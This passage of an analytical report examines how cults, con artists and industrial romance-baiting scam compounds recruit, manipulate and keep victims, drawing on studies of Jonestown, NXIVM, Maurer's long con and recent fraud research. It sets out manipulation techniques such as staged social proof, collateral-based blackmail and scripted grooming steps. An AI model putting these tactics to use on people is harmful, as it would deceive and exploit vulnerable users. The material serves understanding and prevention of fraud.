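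Leaders also ask for commitment in stages. Lofland and Stark distinguished verbal converts, who said they believed, from total converts, who put their lives at the group's disposal. Members spent about 11 months persuading one woman just to give up her flat and move in with them. Two months after she moved, her lukewarm belief had become total dedication, apparently because she was living with the group. She later returned to Germany as a missionary.

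Shared housing and pooled money make members dependent on the group, as they did for Miss Lee's converts, who gave it their wages. Dependence can also be emotional, which is what people fear from companion chatbots. Zablocki's idea of exit costs covers both kinds, since it includes all the losses that a member expects to suffer by leaving. In principle, these could be measured by the bribe needed to get a member to leave, so someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything less than $1 million. The usual costs include shunning and the loss of property or parental rights, according to a press report reposted in the Cult Education Institute's *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*. According to CREST's *Twist How Beliefs May Come and Go*, members weigh these costs against their doubts, and many leave anyway once the beliefs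 no longer convince them.

Leaders use surveillance and punishment to deal with members who waver. Watching everyone constantly takes a lot of work, so they get members to watch each other. When Barker lived in Unification centres, members could discuss things with her that they could hardly raise among themselves, because a fellow member might feel obliged to report any doubts. Hiding doubts also creates false social proof, because if 50 people in a room all have doubts and keep quiet, each of them sees 49 people who appear to believe.

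The sociologist Evan Stark (not the Stark who studied Miss Lee's group) described nearly the same set of methods in violent homes. In his book *Coercive Control* (2007), he argued that the law was wrong to treat domestic abuse as a series of separate assaults. Many abusers cut their partners off from friends, take their money, make rules for everyday activities such as cooking and dressing, and punish small breaches. Stark regarded coercive control as a crime against liberty, and it became a criminal offence in England and Wales in 2015. Many ordinary people practise it successfully on one other person, and their victims often know that they are being mistreated, so obedience and long captivity are poor evidence of a captor's charisma or eloquence.

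Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became a counsellor, turned ideas like these into a checklist, the BITE model, which sorts methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Former members often use it to judge their old groups. For his 2020 doctoral dissertation, Hassan surveyed people about their groups and found that a group that scored high on some items usually scored high on the rest. This suggests the checklist measures something consistent, but it doesn't show that the methods work. Researchers would have to check whether high-scoring groups keep more of their recruits than similar low-scoring ones, and whether outside observers would give the same scores as unhappy former members. No published study seems to have done either.

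### What Jim Jones did with words

Jim Jones, an ordained minister, founded the Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. By the mid-1970s it had several thousand members. Jones preached racial equality and socialism to black and white people together when many American churches were segregated. By all accounts he was a powerful speaker, but he also relied on aides to deceive people. They collected private details about visitors so that he could appear to read minds, and they passed off pieces of animal tissue as tumours he had removed by faith healing.

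Besides sermons, the Temple provided care homes, meals, legal help and treatment for drug addiction. Barker notes that it was unusual among the new movements because a large share of its members were poor or otherwise disadvantaged, and for these people joining was often a good bargain. Members gave the Temple their wages and sometimes their houses. In California they could still leave, and a number did, although some of them reported threats.

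In 1977, as the press began to investigate him, Jones moved to a farming settlement that the Temple was building in the jungle of Guyana. About a thousand people ended up there. Most of the adults went willingly, and getting them to go is probably the most that Jones achieved mainly by persuasion. But they came from a congregation that doubters had been leaving for twenty years, and many had relatives who were going too.

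Once his followers arrived at Jonestown, Jones relied much less on persuasion. The settlement was about 150 miles from the capital, and the easiest ways out were by small plane or boat. Deborah Layton, an aide who escaped in May 1978, described conditions there in a sworn statement. Staff had confiscated residents' passports and money, as scam compounds do to their workers today. Armed guards kept people in, censors read their letters, and loudspeakers broadcast Jones's voice across the fields for hours every day. Residents worked long days on poor food, then sat through meetings late into the night. Those who complained risked beatings, confinement or sedation.

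Jones also had the residents rehearse their deaths. On at least one night they lined up to drink a liquid that he said was poison, and he told them afterwards that it had been a test. Those who drank had publicly obeyed an order to take poison and survived. If the order came again, residents had some reason to think it was another test, and refusing would mark them as disloyal.

In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and about 15 residents asked to leave with him. Others had slipped away into the jungle that morning. Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four other people at the airstrip. Jones told the residents that soldiers would now come and torture their children. Armed guards surrounded the crowd at the final meeting. On a tape of the meeting, Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and other residents shout her down.

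The babies died first, from cyanide that people squirted into their mouths with syringes. The older children died next, then the adults. More than 900 people died, according to Barker's review, including nearly 300 under 17 and 200 over 65. Barker also reports that guards shot several people who tried to escape, but later investigators found only two gunshot deaths in the settlement, those of Jones and a nurse.

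Jim Jones talked at most about 600 people into killing themselves, not the 900 commonly claimed, because the rest were children who had no real choice. Some of the adults undoubtedly drank the poison willingly. Others drank it in front of armed guards, some of them after seeing their children die. Nobody can tell how many adults were in each group.

Temple members outside Jonestown provide a comparison. Several dozen were staying at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital, and were ordered by radio to kill themselves. One devoted aide killed herself, and her three children died with her. The others, including some of Jones's sons, refused. Members in San Francisco did not kill themselves either. These people had listened to Jones for years, but they had no guards around them and no crowd lining up for the poison. The comparison is imperfect because they may have differed from the people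 in Jonestown in other ways, but it suggests that Jones's words alone had little power to make people kill themselves.

### NXIVM and educated recruits

NXIVM (pronounced "Nexium") attracted followers without moving them to a remote settlement. Keith Raniere and Nancy Salzman founded it near Albany, New York, in 1998 as a company that sold self-improvement courses. Around 16,000 people took at least one course, including actors, business owners and two heiresses to the Seagram drinks fortune. The courses were expensive, and each led to another, so the customers who reached the inner circle had already shown they would pay, recruit their friends and defer to Raniere.

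In 2015 Raniere set up a secret group within NXIVM. Its members invited other women to join what they called a women's mentoring circle, and many recruits did not know that he was in charge. Each woman had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or a damaging confession about her family, before she learned the details, and she had to keep supplying more afterwards. Members called the women who had recruited them "masters", followed near-starvation diets, answered messages at all hours of the night and let the group brand them with a symbol that contained Raniere's initials. Some had to have sex with him. A court convicted Raniere of sex trafficking, forced labour conspiracy and other crimes in 2019, and later sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

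These women lived in ordinary American towns and had telephones and passports. The collateral deterred them from leaving, much as guards and distance had in Guyana, because a woman who left could expect the group to publish it. Raniere deceived them about what they were joining and had a means of blackmail before they found out. Education gave them little protection, because these methods didn't depend on a foolish argument that an educated person would see through. The secret group probably had no more than one or two hundred members. Even 160 would be only 1% of the people who had taken a course.

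### The dispute over brainwashing

Scholars have argued for about forty years over whether any of this should be called brainwashing. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer was the best-known defender of the idea. She interviewed large numbers of former members, many of whom described panic attacks, trouble making decisions and a sense of having been someone else. In *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, Ofshe and Singer argue that a group can produce a highly "deployable" member by combining a new worldview with peer monitoring, rewards and punishments. Singer thought this kind of psychological pressure could work better than the physical force used in the Chinese prisons.

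Her evidence had a serious selection problem. Many former members had been through "deprogramming", in which people hired by their families kidnapped them and held them until they renounced the group. Barker's review reports that deprogrammed people give much harsher accounts of their groups than people who left on their own. The deprogrammed share was 70% in one survey of former members and 13% in another, so the choice of sample could greatly affect the findings. As Richardson points out, deprogrammers also taught their captives that they had been brainwashed, which makes the captives' later testimony hard to treat as independent evidence. In 1987 the American Psychological Association refused to endorse a report by a task force that Singer led, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

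Barker and Richardson argue that if the groups had a technique that could overpower anyone, they should have grown large and kept their members. Instead most stayed tiny, and most recruits soon left without anyone's help. Richardson also cites studies in which members became less distressed or stopped using drugs after joining. Galanter called this a relief effect, and it gives people an ordinary reason to stay. Yet in a survey of 383 people in one Nevada county, 78% believed in brainwashing and 30% thought that nobody would join a cult without it.

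Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the concept of brainwashing, accepted much of this. His theory doesn't try to explain recruitment, because he assumes that attractive groups will always find some seekers. Brainwashing, in his sense, is a process that a group applies to some of its existing members. The group strips away their old identity, gets them to identify with the group, and leads them through a symbolic death and rebirth. If it works, they obey even when no one is watching, and the thought of leaving terrifies them. Figures on how many guests walk out of a first workshop can't refute this theory, since those guests never went through the process.

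No evidence could refute the brainwashing theory if its defenders could say that anyone who left was never properly brainwashed. To avoid this problem, Zablocki defined brainwashing by what a group does, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers could then check whether members who go through the process become more obedient than members who don't. Zablocki said he was offering a theory to test and did not claim to have proved it.

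Money and loyalty made the argument worse. Kent and Lindquist describe scholars on both sides who earned fees as expert witnesses, and others who attended conferences paid for by the movements they studied. Barker attended such conferences and defended the practice, but she insisted on independent funding for her own research.

The two camps now disagree less than they seem to. Kent and Lindquist report that Barker later interviewed a woman convicted of terrorism who had been groomed to be a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible" degree. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who once belonged to a political cult, uses the term "bounded choice" for the situation of members under this kind of control. They still make decisions, but their world is so narrow that obedience seems the only sensible choice. Lalich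 too thinks that the intense pressure usually starts after recruitment.

It is uncertain how much the pressure makes people more devoted and how much it merely drives out the doubtful. Suppose that 100 people join a group, of whom 30 are naturally devoted and 70 are doubtful, and that 5% of the devoted and 60% of the doubtful leave each year. After two years about 27 of the devoted and 11 of the doubtful remain, which is close to the 40 in 100 that Barker's figures imply. The devoted share has risen from 30% to about 70%, although nobody has become more devoted. A visitor who met only the remaining members might well credit the leader with their devotion.

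Sorting can't fully explain members' devotion, since Lofland and Stark watched individuals change after they moved in. To separate the effects of sorting from such changes, researchers would have to measure people's devotion when they joined, follow everyone, including those who left, and compare groups that used the full set of controls with groups that did not. Barker complained in 1986 that few studies of new religions had used any control groups.

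## How do confidence tricksters choose, cultivate and keep their marks?

A high-demand group may take months to get hold of a member's savings. The best confidence tricksters of early twentieth-century America could do it within days or weeks of meeting someone on a train. *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) is the classic account of their methods. Maurer, a linguist who studied criminal slang, learned how the swindles worked by talking to the men who ran them. These men were professional liars who took pride in their work, so the book is better evidence of what they did than of how often it succeeded.

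### The stages of the long con

A short con takes only the cash that a mark, the intended victim, is carrying, while a long con sends him home to fetch the rest of his money. adiamond.me's *The Big Con* (2023), a summary of Maurer's book, describes an early long con called the wire. A respectable-looking traveller, the roper, made friends with the mark and told him about a disgruntled telegraph clerk who could delay horse-racing results long enough to bet on a horse that had already won. The clerk was really the insideman, the con man who ran the scheme. The mark bet $100 and won $500. He then went home, turned what he owned into cash and came back to bet it all, but a "misunderstanding" between the roper and the clerk put his money on the wrong horse.

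Maurer divides such a con into ten steps, which fit into six stages:

| Stage | What the con men did | Main levers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the mark | Looked among travellers for someone with money and a willingness to cheat | Target selection, isolation |
| Gaining trust | Made friends, then introduced the insideman | Time |
| Showing the scheme | Explained a dishonest "sure thing" | Target selection, isolation through secrecy |
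| The small early win | Let the mark make a real profit | Time, in the form of small steps |
| The large stake | Worked out how much the mark could raise, sent him to get it, and took it in a room full of accomplices | Social proof |
| The exit | Hurried the mark out of town and bribed the police | False threats, consolation |

In the first stage, ropers looked for prosperous men who were away from home, a little lonely and eager to talk, according to Law & Liberty's *Homo Sapiens*, a review of Maurer's book and a more recent book by the psychologist Maria Konnikova. They liked dentists, boastful men, and bankers who could "borrow" other people's money. They avoided lawyers and assumed that professors were too poor to bother with. A traveller was also far from anyone who might warn him, so the roper didn't have to isolate him.

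The third stage screened marks again, because those who found the scheme too dishonest dropped out before the gang had spent much on them. The con men's saying that you can't cheat an honest man held for this scheme because honest people wouldn't take part, but other frauds catch honest people too. Konnikova describes an American art dealer who sold forged Rothkos and Pollocks in good faith after hearing an absorbing story about a private collector.

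The most impressive part of the long con is the mark's trip home to get his money. He spent days or weeks away from the con men, with time to think and friends to consult, and still returned with his life savings. According to adiamond.me, marks invariably came back, which sounds exaggerated. But the scheme kept the mark isolated even when nobody was watching him, because he couldn't easily ask his banker for advice without admitting that he planned to cheat a bookmaker.

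### The big store

The mark lost his money in a fake betting club or broker's office where everyone else was an accomplice. Con men called this a big store. The idea came from Ben Marks, a card sharp who opened a shop in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in about 1870 and filled the window with goods priced at a dollar each. When people came in for the bargains, he steered them to rigged card games, and he never sold any of the goods.

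Later gangs made the setting part of the deception. Around 1900 Buck Boatwright, who ran fixed prize fights in Missouri and Kansas, had accomplices bet large sums in front of the mark and put the money in a safe. The safe had a second door at the back, so an assistant in the next room could take the cash out and give it to the next accomplice to bet. The betting rooms that followed had clerks, results boards and crowds of people posing as lucky gamblers. They carried thick rolls of banknotes that were mostly one-dollar bills with a hundred-dollar bill on each side.

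This is almost purely social proof. It also defeats the checks that Hugo Mercier thinks protect people from false claims. The mark had seen the method work, had collected winnings himself, and could watch other people getting rich. A careful person might have drawn the same conclusion from this evidence.

Staging the evidence took money and organisation more than eloquence. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker From 50 Paces* follows J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher, through a con with nine acts. The gang had written the dialogue so that each of Norfleet's replies would be the most predictable one for a man in his position. A gang could reuse such a script on one mark after another. Still, the insideman needed real talent, because he had to keep the mark under control for weeks and improvise when something went wrong. In a passage that biblio-excerptise reproduces, Maurer calls him the star of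 a cast of merely competent actors.

The gangs also paid for protection. In Denver, Lou Blonger bribed people in the courts, the jails and the mayor's office for years, according to CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con*. The district attorney who investigated him had already found that the city's small stock-market cons all followed the same script, which gives Maurer's account some support from someone who wasn't a con man.

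### Cooling the mark out

The con men still had to get rid of the mark, who had just lost everything. In some versions, the insideman blamed the roper for the mistake and shot him with blanks, and the gang used chicken blood to fake the wound. The mark then believed he was an accomplice to murder and willingly left on the next train. Like the empty threats discussed earlier, this gave the gang some of the power of coercion without using force.

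Other marks got angry, and one of the gang might stay behind to console them. Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, argues that the lost money explained only part of their distress. By joining the scheme, a mark had committed himself to believing he was a shrewd man who could make money quickly, and the loss proved him wrong. The "cooler" helped him find an account of events he could accept. The cooler might let the mark rage until he calmed down, keep alive a faint hope that the money wasn't lost, or let him leave with his dignity intact. Goffman, a sociologist, was mainly interested in how people cope with ordinary failures, such as losing a job or a fiancé, and gives no figures on fraud victims.

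A mark who went home quietly could hide his failure. If he complained, he had to admit that he had tried to cheat someone, and the police he told were often in the gang's pay. If he led Denver officers back to the fake stock exchange, they found an empty room. According to Maurer, con men and police officials agreed that about 90% of victims never complained. This is a guess, since nobody could have counted the victims who stayed silent.

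Some victims came back after being conned because they blamed bad luck or a clumsy partner and still believed in the scheme. According to adiamond.me, many marks went on believing even when everyone around them could see the fraud. Pride gives them a reason to keep believing, since they would otherwise have to accept that they were fools. Fraudsters know this and have kept "sucker lists" of promising targets since the late nineteenth century.

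### Seven principles and some clumsy scammers

Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson, who performed cons on hidden camera for the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, tried to work out which human weaknesses such tricks have in common. Schneier on Security's *The Psychology of Being Scammed* introduces their paper, which drew on a dozen or so scenarios. Most of their seven principles also turn up in the emails that Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019), in *The gift of the gab*, collected from people who advertised flats they didn't own:

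1. Distraction: people who are absorbed in one thing miss another. A mark watching thousands of dollars change hands doesn't study the staff.
2. Social compliance: people tend to obey authority. Scammers said that their solicitor insisted on advance payment.
3. Herd: this is social proof under another name. One scammer mentioned a previous tenant who had paid in the same way without any trouble.
4. Dishonesty: people who have done something illegal are reluctant to go to the police.
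5. Kindness: most people like to help. One "landlord" had supposedly moved to Africa after both parents died in an accident.
6. Need and greed: people who badly want something are easier to lead. Luxury flats in Manhattan reappeared as flats in London at a quarter of the price.
7. Time: people decide less carefully when they have to hurry. Scammers often claimed that another tenant was about to take the flat.

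A persuader can use these principles without much skill. Van Der Zee and colleagues held 44 email conversations with, they think, 21 scammers. Almost every conversation contained several language errors. The seven scammers they encountered more than once all reused scripts, and mostly wrote something new only when the target hesitated. Some scammers emailed the wrong person or signed with the wrong name, and in a quarter of the conversations it never became clear how to pay. The researchers compare them to sales staff at a car dealership. They estimate that this type of fraud takes £2 million to £10 million a year in Britain, although they couldn't tell whether these scammers had earned anything.

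### Why an unbelievable story can pay

Many email scammers tell stories that most people find comical. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) cites a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of which gave Nigeria as the source of the money. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that naming a country so well known for this fraud helps the scammer by putting most people off.

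Suppose a scammer could approach N people, and a share d of them would eventually pay. Each of these gives the scammer a net gain of G. Each of the others costs C in wasted effort, mainly on long correspondence with people who back out. If the scammer pursued everyone, the profit would be

profit = N × [d × G − (1 − d) × C]

This is positive only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If a failed attempt costs a tenth of what a success earns, for instance, about one person in eleven has to pay. For most frauds the real share is far lower, so the scammer has to be selective. The first email costs almost nothing to send, and the work begins only when someone replies. If a share t of the future victims reply, and a share f of everyone else, then

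profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A less believable scam email draws replies from a smaller share of both the people who would pay and the people who never would. When victims are rare, non-payers vastly outnumber them, so even a small drop in the reply rate among non-payers can save the scammer more than the lost victims were worth.

In an invented example, a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay. Each victim is worth $2,000, and each false lead wastes $20 of effort.

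| | Believable email | Far-fetched email |
|---|---|---|
| Future victims who reply | 90 | 50 |
| Others who reply | about 10,000 (1%) | about 100 (0.01%) |
| Gain from victims | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Wasted effort | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | −$20,000 | $98,000 |

The far-fetched email catches 40 fewer victims but makes a profit where the believable one makes a loss. If one person in 100 would pay, the believable email would make more, with a profit of about $17.8 million against $10 million. With these numbers, the far-fetched email is more profitable only when fewer than about one person in 4,000 would pay. It would also lose its advantage if answering doubters cost nothing.

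Herley did not test his model on real scammers, who may never have reasoned this way. Perhaps they copied old scripts, as the rental scammers did, and didn't know how odd they sounded. Even then, the model could explain why such stories survive, since scammers who used them would waste less time.

The same reasoning applies to the long con. Each attempt took a roper, an inside man and a roomful of accomplices, so a failure wasted many people's work. An openly dishonest proposal screened out unsuitable marks early, much as a far-fetched email does.

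### Trust that spreads by itself

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran one of the largest known Ponzi schemes without needing actors or a strange story. In a Ponzi scheme, a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

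Madoff found many of his investors through Jewish charities, country clubs and family friends. New investors often knew someone who had received steady profits for years and had withdrawn money easily. These people were sincere, so Madoff did not have to hire anyone to pose as a satisfied investor, as the operators of a big store did. The steady profits worked like the small early win in other cons, but they continued for decades. Other investors came through funds that passed their clients' savings on to him, and many of them never met him. Some professionals looked at his figures and stayed away, and the analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned regulators that the returns were impossible.

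Madoff's reputation was important in attracting investors, and he must have been good at maintaining it. But satisfied customers did much of the persuading, because their friends trusted them more than they would have trusted a salesman.

### The legend of Frank Abagnale

Frank Abagnale may be the most famous con artist, thanks to his memoir and Steven Spielberg's film *Catch Me If You Can* (2002). He claims that in his teens and early twenties he posed as an airline pilot, a doctor, a lawyer and a professor, and cashed more than $2 million in bad cheques in over 26 countries. WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?* reports that the journalist Alan Logan checked this story against public records and found that Abagnale spent most of the years between 16 and 20 in prison. In 1978 a spokesman for Pan Am, supposedly one of his main victims, said that the airline's security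 staff had checked and "it never happened".

Abagnale responded to such reports by saying that his victims were too embarrassed to admit the truth. This claim is hard to refute, because real victims often are embarrassed. He told WHYY that he hadn't read Logan's book and didn't think it deserved a comment.

The con that Logan could confirm is much smaller. In 1969 Abagnale, dressed as a pilot, followed a flight attendant up and down the East Coast and then turned up at her parents' house in Baton Rouge. Her parents trusted him and took him in, although she knew him better and did not trust him. He bought them flowers and dinners with cheques he had stolen from them. He took about $1,200 from the family, and more from local businesses, before police arrested him.

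Anyone who cites the film as proof of what a gifted talker can do is therefore relying on a convicted thief's word. Abagnale did get millions of people to believe a false story, and two newspaper investigations in 1978 hardly slowed him. But his audiences had paid for entertainment and lost nothing by believing him.

### Who falls for fraud?

The evidence, though thin, gives little support to the common belief that fraud victims are foolish. A University of Exeter study for Britain's consumer regulator found that victims were not generally poor decision-makers and were often professionals or successful business people, according to Holy Kaw's *7 psychological principles of scam artists* (2010). Between 10% and 20% had fallen for scams repeatedly. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, from flyingpenguin, cites a linguist who found that the victims of Nigerian scam emails were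 mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers.

The findings about professionals fit poorly with Herley's description of the ideal victim as extremely gullible, but a person can be clever at work and gullible about one particular offer. Professionals also have more money to steal. None of these findings shows that professionals are more susceptible than other people, because nobody compared the victims with similar people who refused the same fraudulent offer.

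Circumstances may matter as much as character. Van Der Zee and colleagues surveyed four Cambridge students who had lost money to rental scammers. All four had degrees, and three had been trying to rent from a distance, which makes it hard to view a flat. The researchers also cite a study that linked victimhood to extraversion and openness, traits that few people would take as signs of low intelligence.

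Experience of scams doesn't obviously protect people either. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) found no correlation across 12 countries between how common scams were and the share of targeted people who lost money, though with so few countries it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Could a con man take anyone?

A test of how well a con man does with an arbitrary person would need someone else to choose the person. *The Real Hustle* came fairly close to this, since Wilson tried his tricks on members of the public who didn't know about the programme. But the performers presumably still chose whom to approach, and television producers have good reason to broadcast the tricks that work.

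In the long con, ropers, who recruited the marks, chose people with money and few scruples and dropped those who lost interest. The gang then surrounded the rest with false evidence, in a town where it had bribed the police. Most of the gang's success seems to have come from this selection, staging and bribery. Personal skill probably made the greatest difference in the weeks when the insideman had to keep a well-chosen mark from having second thoughts.

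Most people may still be vulnerable to some con. The con men whom Maurer interviewed said that other con men were easy marks, usually because they gambled, even though nobody knew the tricks better. Herley imagines 10,000 scams, each of which works on a different one in 10,000 people, so that everyone is vulnerable to something. Yet with realistic costs and fairly good information about who is vulnerable to what, scammers would make the most money by leaving more than 99% of people alone, because finding the right scam for each of them would cost too much.

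## How did online fraud turn relationship manipulation into an industry?

The long con needed a talented con artist, the insideman, to manage a wavering victim for weeks. Criminal companies now give most of that work to people with a little training and a script, many of them held captive. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds a relationship with the victim online and then steers them into fake investments. Many researchers avoid the older name, pig-butchering, because it degrades victims by comparing them to animals fattened for slaughter.

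Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level operators, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were forced into the work.

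### How the work is divided

The companies mostly operate from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Recruiters offer well-paid jobs, but new arrivals find they can't leave. The United Nations has estimated that compounds hold more than 200,000 people, according to Fortune (2024). Managers threaten or beat workers who miss their quotas, and keep them in debt with inflated charges. One worker had to pay for "breathing seaside air". High-demand groups use similar methods on their members.

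A typical scam goes through eight steps:

1. Operators contact people in bulk, through messages that seem to have reached a wrong number or through profiles on dating sites and social media.
2. In the first few conversations they find out about the target's job, family, daily schedule and experience of investing. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts.
3. They move promising targets to a private messaging app, where the dating site can't detect the fraud. Some ask the target to delete the dating app as a sign of commitment.
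4. For weeks or months they write every day, share an invented life story and gradually mention their success as investors.
5. Once the target trusts them, they hand the conversation over to senior staff.
6. The target puts a small sum into a fake trading platform, sees a profit and can often withdraw real money.
7. The platform shows larger and larger gains, and the scammer presses for bigger deposits before some opportunity passes.
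8. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the platform demands a fee or reports a frozen account. The demands continue until the target runs out of money or gives up.

Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% worked on the first four steps, and the rest handled the money stages, management, laundering and technology. The researchers apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general. One division is weak evidence for that, but 127 of the 145 insiders also described systematic handovers between staff.

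The operators need little social skill. A Malaysian survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste", although the company also trained its workers to give targets what it called emotional value. Another survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The company chose that job because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and because it explained why the woman didn't need their money. The fake trading platform is cheap. A Chinese survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200, far less than the rent and actors for a big store.

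### Why victims keep paying

The psychologist Monica Whitty developed the best-known model of how online romance fraud works on victims, the Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model (2013), largely from the accounts of people who had lost money or been deceived on dating sites. It begins with someone who strongly wants to find an ideal partner. They come across an ideal profile, and the scammer grooms them with constant attention until they feel close. The next stage is the sting, often a small request at first or an emergency that needs money. If the victim pays, more requests follow. Some victims are also sexually exploited, and some fall for a second scam after discovering the first, for example when a supposed investigator offers to recover their money.

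Whitty compared victims who keep paying to gamblers who have nearly won. Each payment seems to clear the last obstacle before the couple can meet, so when the meeting falls through, it feels like bad luck and encourages another attempt. The scripts that Gressel and colleagues obtained show the scammers' side and fit her model well. They rely on flattery, imitation of the target's interests, invented hardships, signs of wealth, and plans for a future together. They also get the target used to obeying through daily routines and mild instructions that sound like concern.

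The sting in the dating frauds that Whitty studied was mostly a request for gifts or loans, whereas a romance-baiting victim believes the money is still theirs. Suppose a platform shows a balance of $300,000 and demands $30,000 in tax before releasing any of it. A victim who thinks the balance has only a one in five chance of being real would still expect to gain by paying, since a fifth of $300,000 is $60,000. The false balance is the victim's main reason to pay, so the scammer hardly has to argue.

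One victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing for a long time to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. He then talked about moving to the same city and building a life together, and the victim gradually gave in. The scammer was skilful, and the case shows that scammers can win over a sceptical person if they think it is worth the time. But almost every target will say "it's too risky", so an answer to that objection is one of the easiest things to put in a training manual.

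### How much money is involved?

No one has a full count of the losses, and the quoted figures measure different things. The FBI totals the losses that American victims report to it, and FOX 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* gives its figures for 2025. Fortune (2026) and Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) describe an estimate by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Griffin and Mei's *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* traces payments through the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers.

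| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | All internet crime reported by Americans | Sum of victims' reports |
| FBI, 2025 | $11.4 billion | The 181,565 of these complaints that involved cryptocurrency | Sum of victims' reports |
| FBI, 2025 | $7.2 billion | Cryptocurrency investment fraud | Sum of victims' reports |
| United Nations, 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion | Online scams on victims in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand | Estimate |
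| Griffin and Mei, 2021–2023 | $27.8 billion a year | Cryptocurrency moved into suspicious exchange accounts | Estimate |

The FBI's figure of $7.2 billion is probably the closest estimate of American losses from romance-baiting, but it leaves out losses that victims didn't report and includes investment frauds that involved no romance. The UN estimate covers many kinds of scam. It is at least three times the estimate for 2023, though part of the increase could come from better counting.

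Griffin and Mei's figure measures money moved. *More on pig butchering* (2024) points out that an earlier version of their total, $75.3 billion, counted some money twice because scammers had passed it from one exchange to another. Another draft of Griffin and Mei's paper puts the amount that came from Western exchanges at $5.6 billion a year. They also found that scammers send small payments to exchanges that American and European investors commonly use, over 32,000 a year in one draft and over 98,000 in the other. Either count suggests that scammers treat the early withdrawal in step six as a routine business expense.

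A scammer's earnings per person contacted are much harder to estimate, because nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people they contact. As a rough guess, if scammers approached each of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States at least once in 2025, there was about one cryptocurrency complaint for every 1,500 adults approached, and reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud were about $27 per adult. If the average adult was approached 20 times, scammers earned about $1.40 per approach.

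These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Many victims never report their losses, scammers may have missed large parts of the population, and the complaints include other crimes. But even if only one victim in ten complained, more than 99% of the people approached would have kept their money. The industry can still profit because the average reported loss in a cryptocurrency complaint was about $63,000. A few victims lose far more. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Kansas banker, the kind of target ropers once looked for on trains, with embezzling $47.1 million from his own bank as part of such a scam.

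### The Prince Group

*United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025) is the US Department of Justice's indictment of the founder of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The case has made public what prosecutors say are the group's own records. Prosecutors allege that the group ran at least ten compounds where trafficked workers carried out scams behind high walls and barbed wire. Chen allegedly kept a ledger listing the frauds run on each floor of one site and the countries they targeted, with several floors assigned to "scripted chat".

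According to the indictment, two facilities used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts, about 61 per phone. Internal documents included instructions for building rapport with victims and advice against using profile photos of women who were "too beautiful", because these looked fake. Executives also allegedly bribed officials to warn them of raids, much as Lou Blonger paid for protection in Denver. One of Chen's associates boasted that in 2018 the group earned more than $30 million a day from romance-baiting and related activities. That would be about $11 billion a year, but the figure may be exaggerated, since criminals have reasons to inflate their earnings when talking to each other.

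Chen denies the American charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*, and hundreds of court filings concern the ownership of the bitcoin that the United States seized. Cambodia detained him and sent him to China in January 2026. Chinese authorities formally arrested him on July 6, according to Zhang's *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (2026), and the added injury charge could bring the death penalty. In October Cambodia froze nearly $1 billion of the group's assets and began seeking Interpol notices for at least 29 other people, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026). The United States then announced a third round of sanctions (Kiripost, *US Sanctions Two Cambodians, 23 Local Companies Linked to Prince Group*).

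Cambodia's government says it shut down 663 scam operations between July 2025 and August 2026 and that no large sites remain. Xinhua's *Cambodia freezes over 300 mln USD linked to online scam networks* (2026) reports the government's claim that the remaining scammers have moved to rented rooms, guesthouses, vehicles and coffee shops. The government has an interest in claiming success. But if the scammers have moved as it says, they will find it harder to house and guard hundreds of workers and have more reason to replace them with software.

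### What operators already do with AI

Gressel and colleagues began asking interviewees about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they spoke to from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators used it to suggest replies to victims' messages, translate conversations into languages they didn't speak, and rewrite clumsy drafts in the tone of, for example, an upper-class professional. They used face-swapping software for occasional short video calls. Some companies were also testing AI-written opening messages and tools that let one worker talk to several victims at once.

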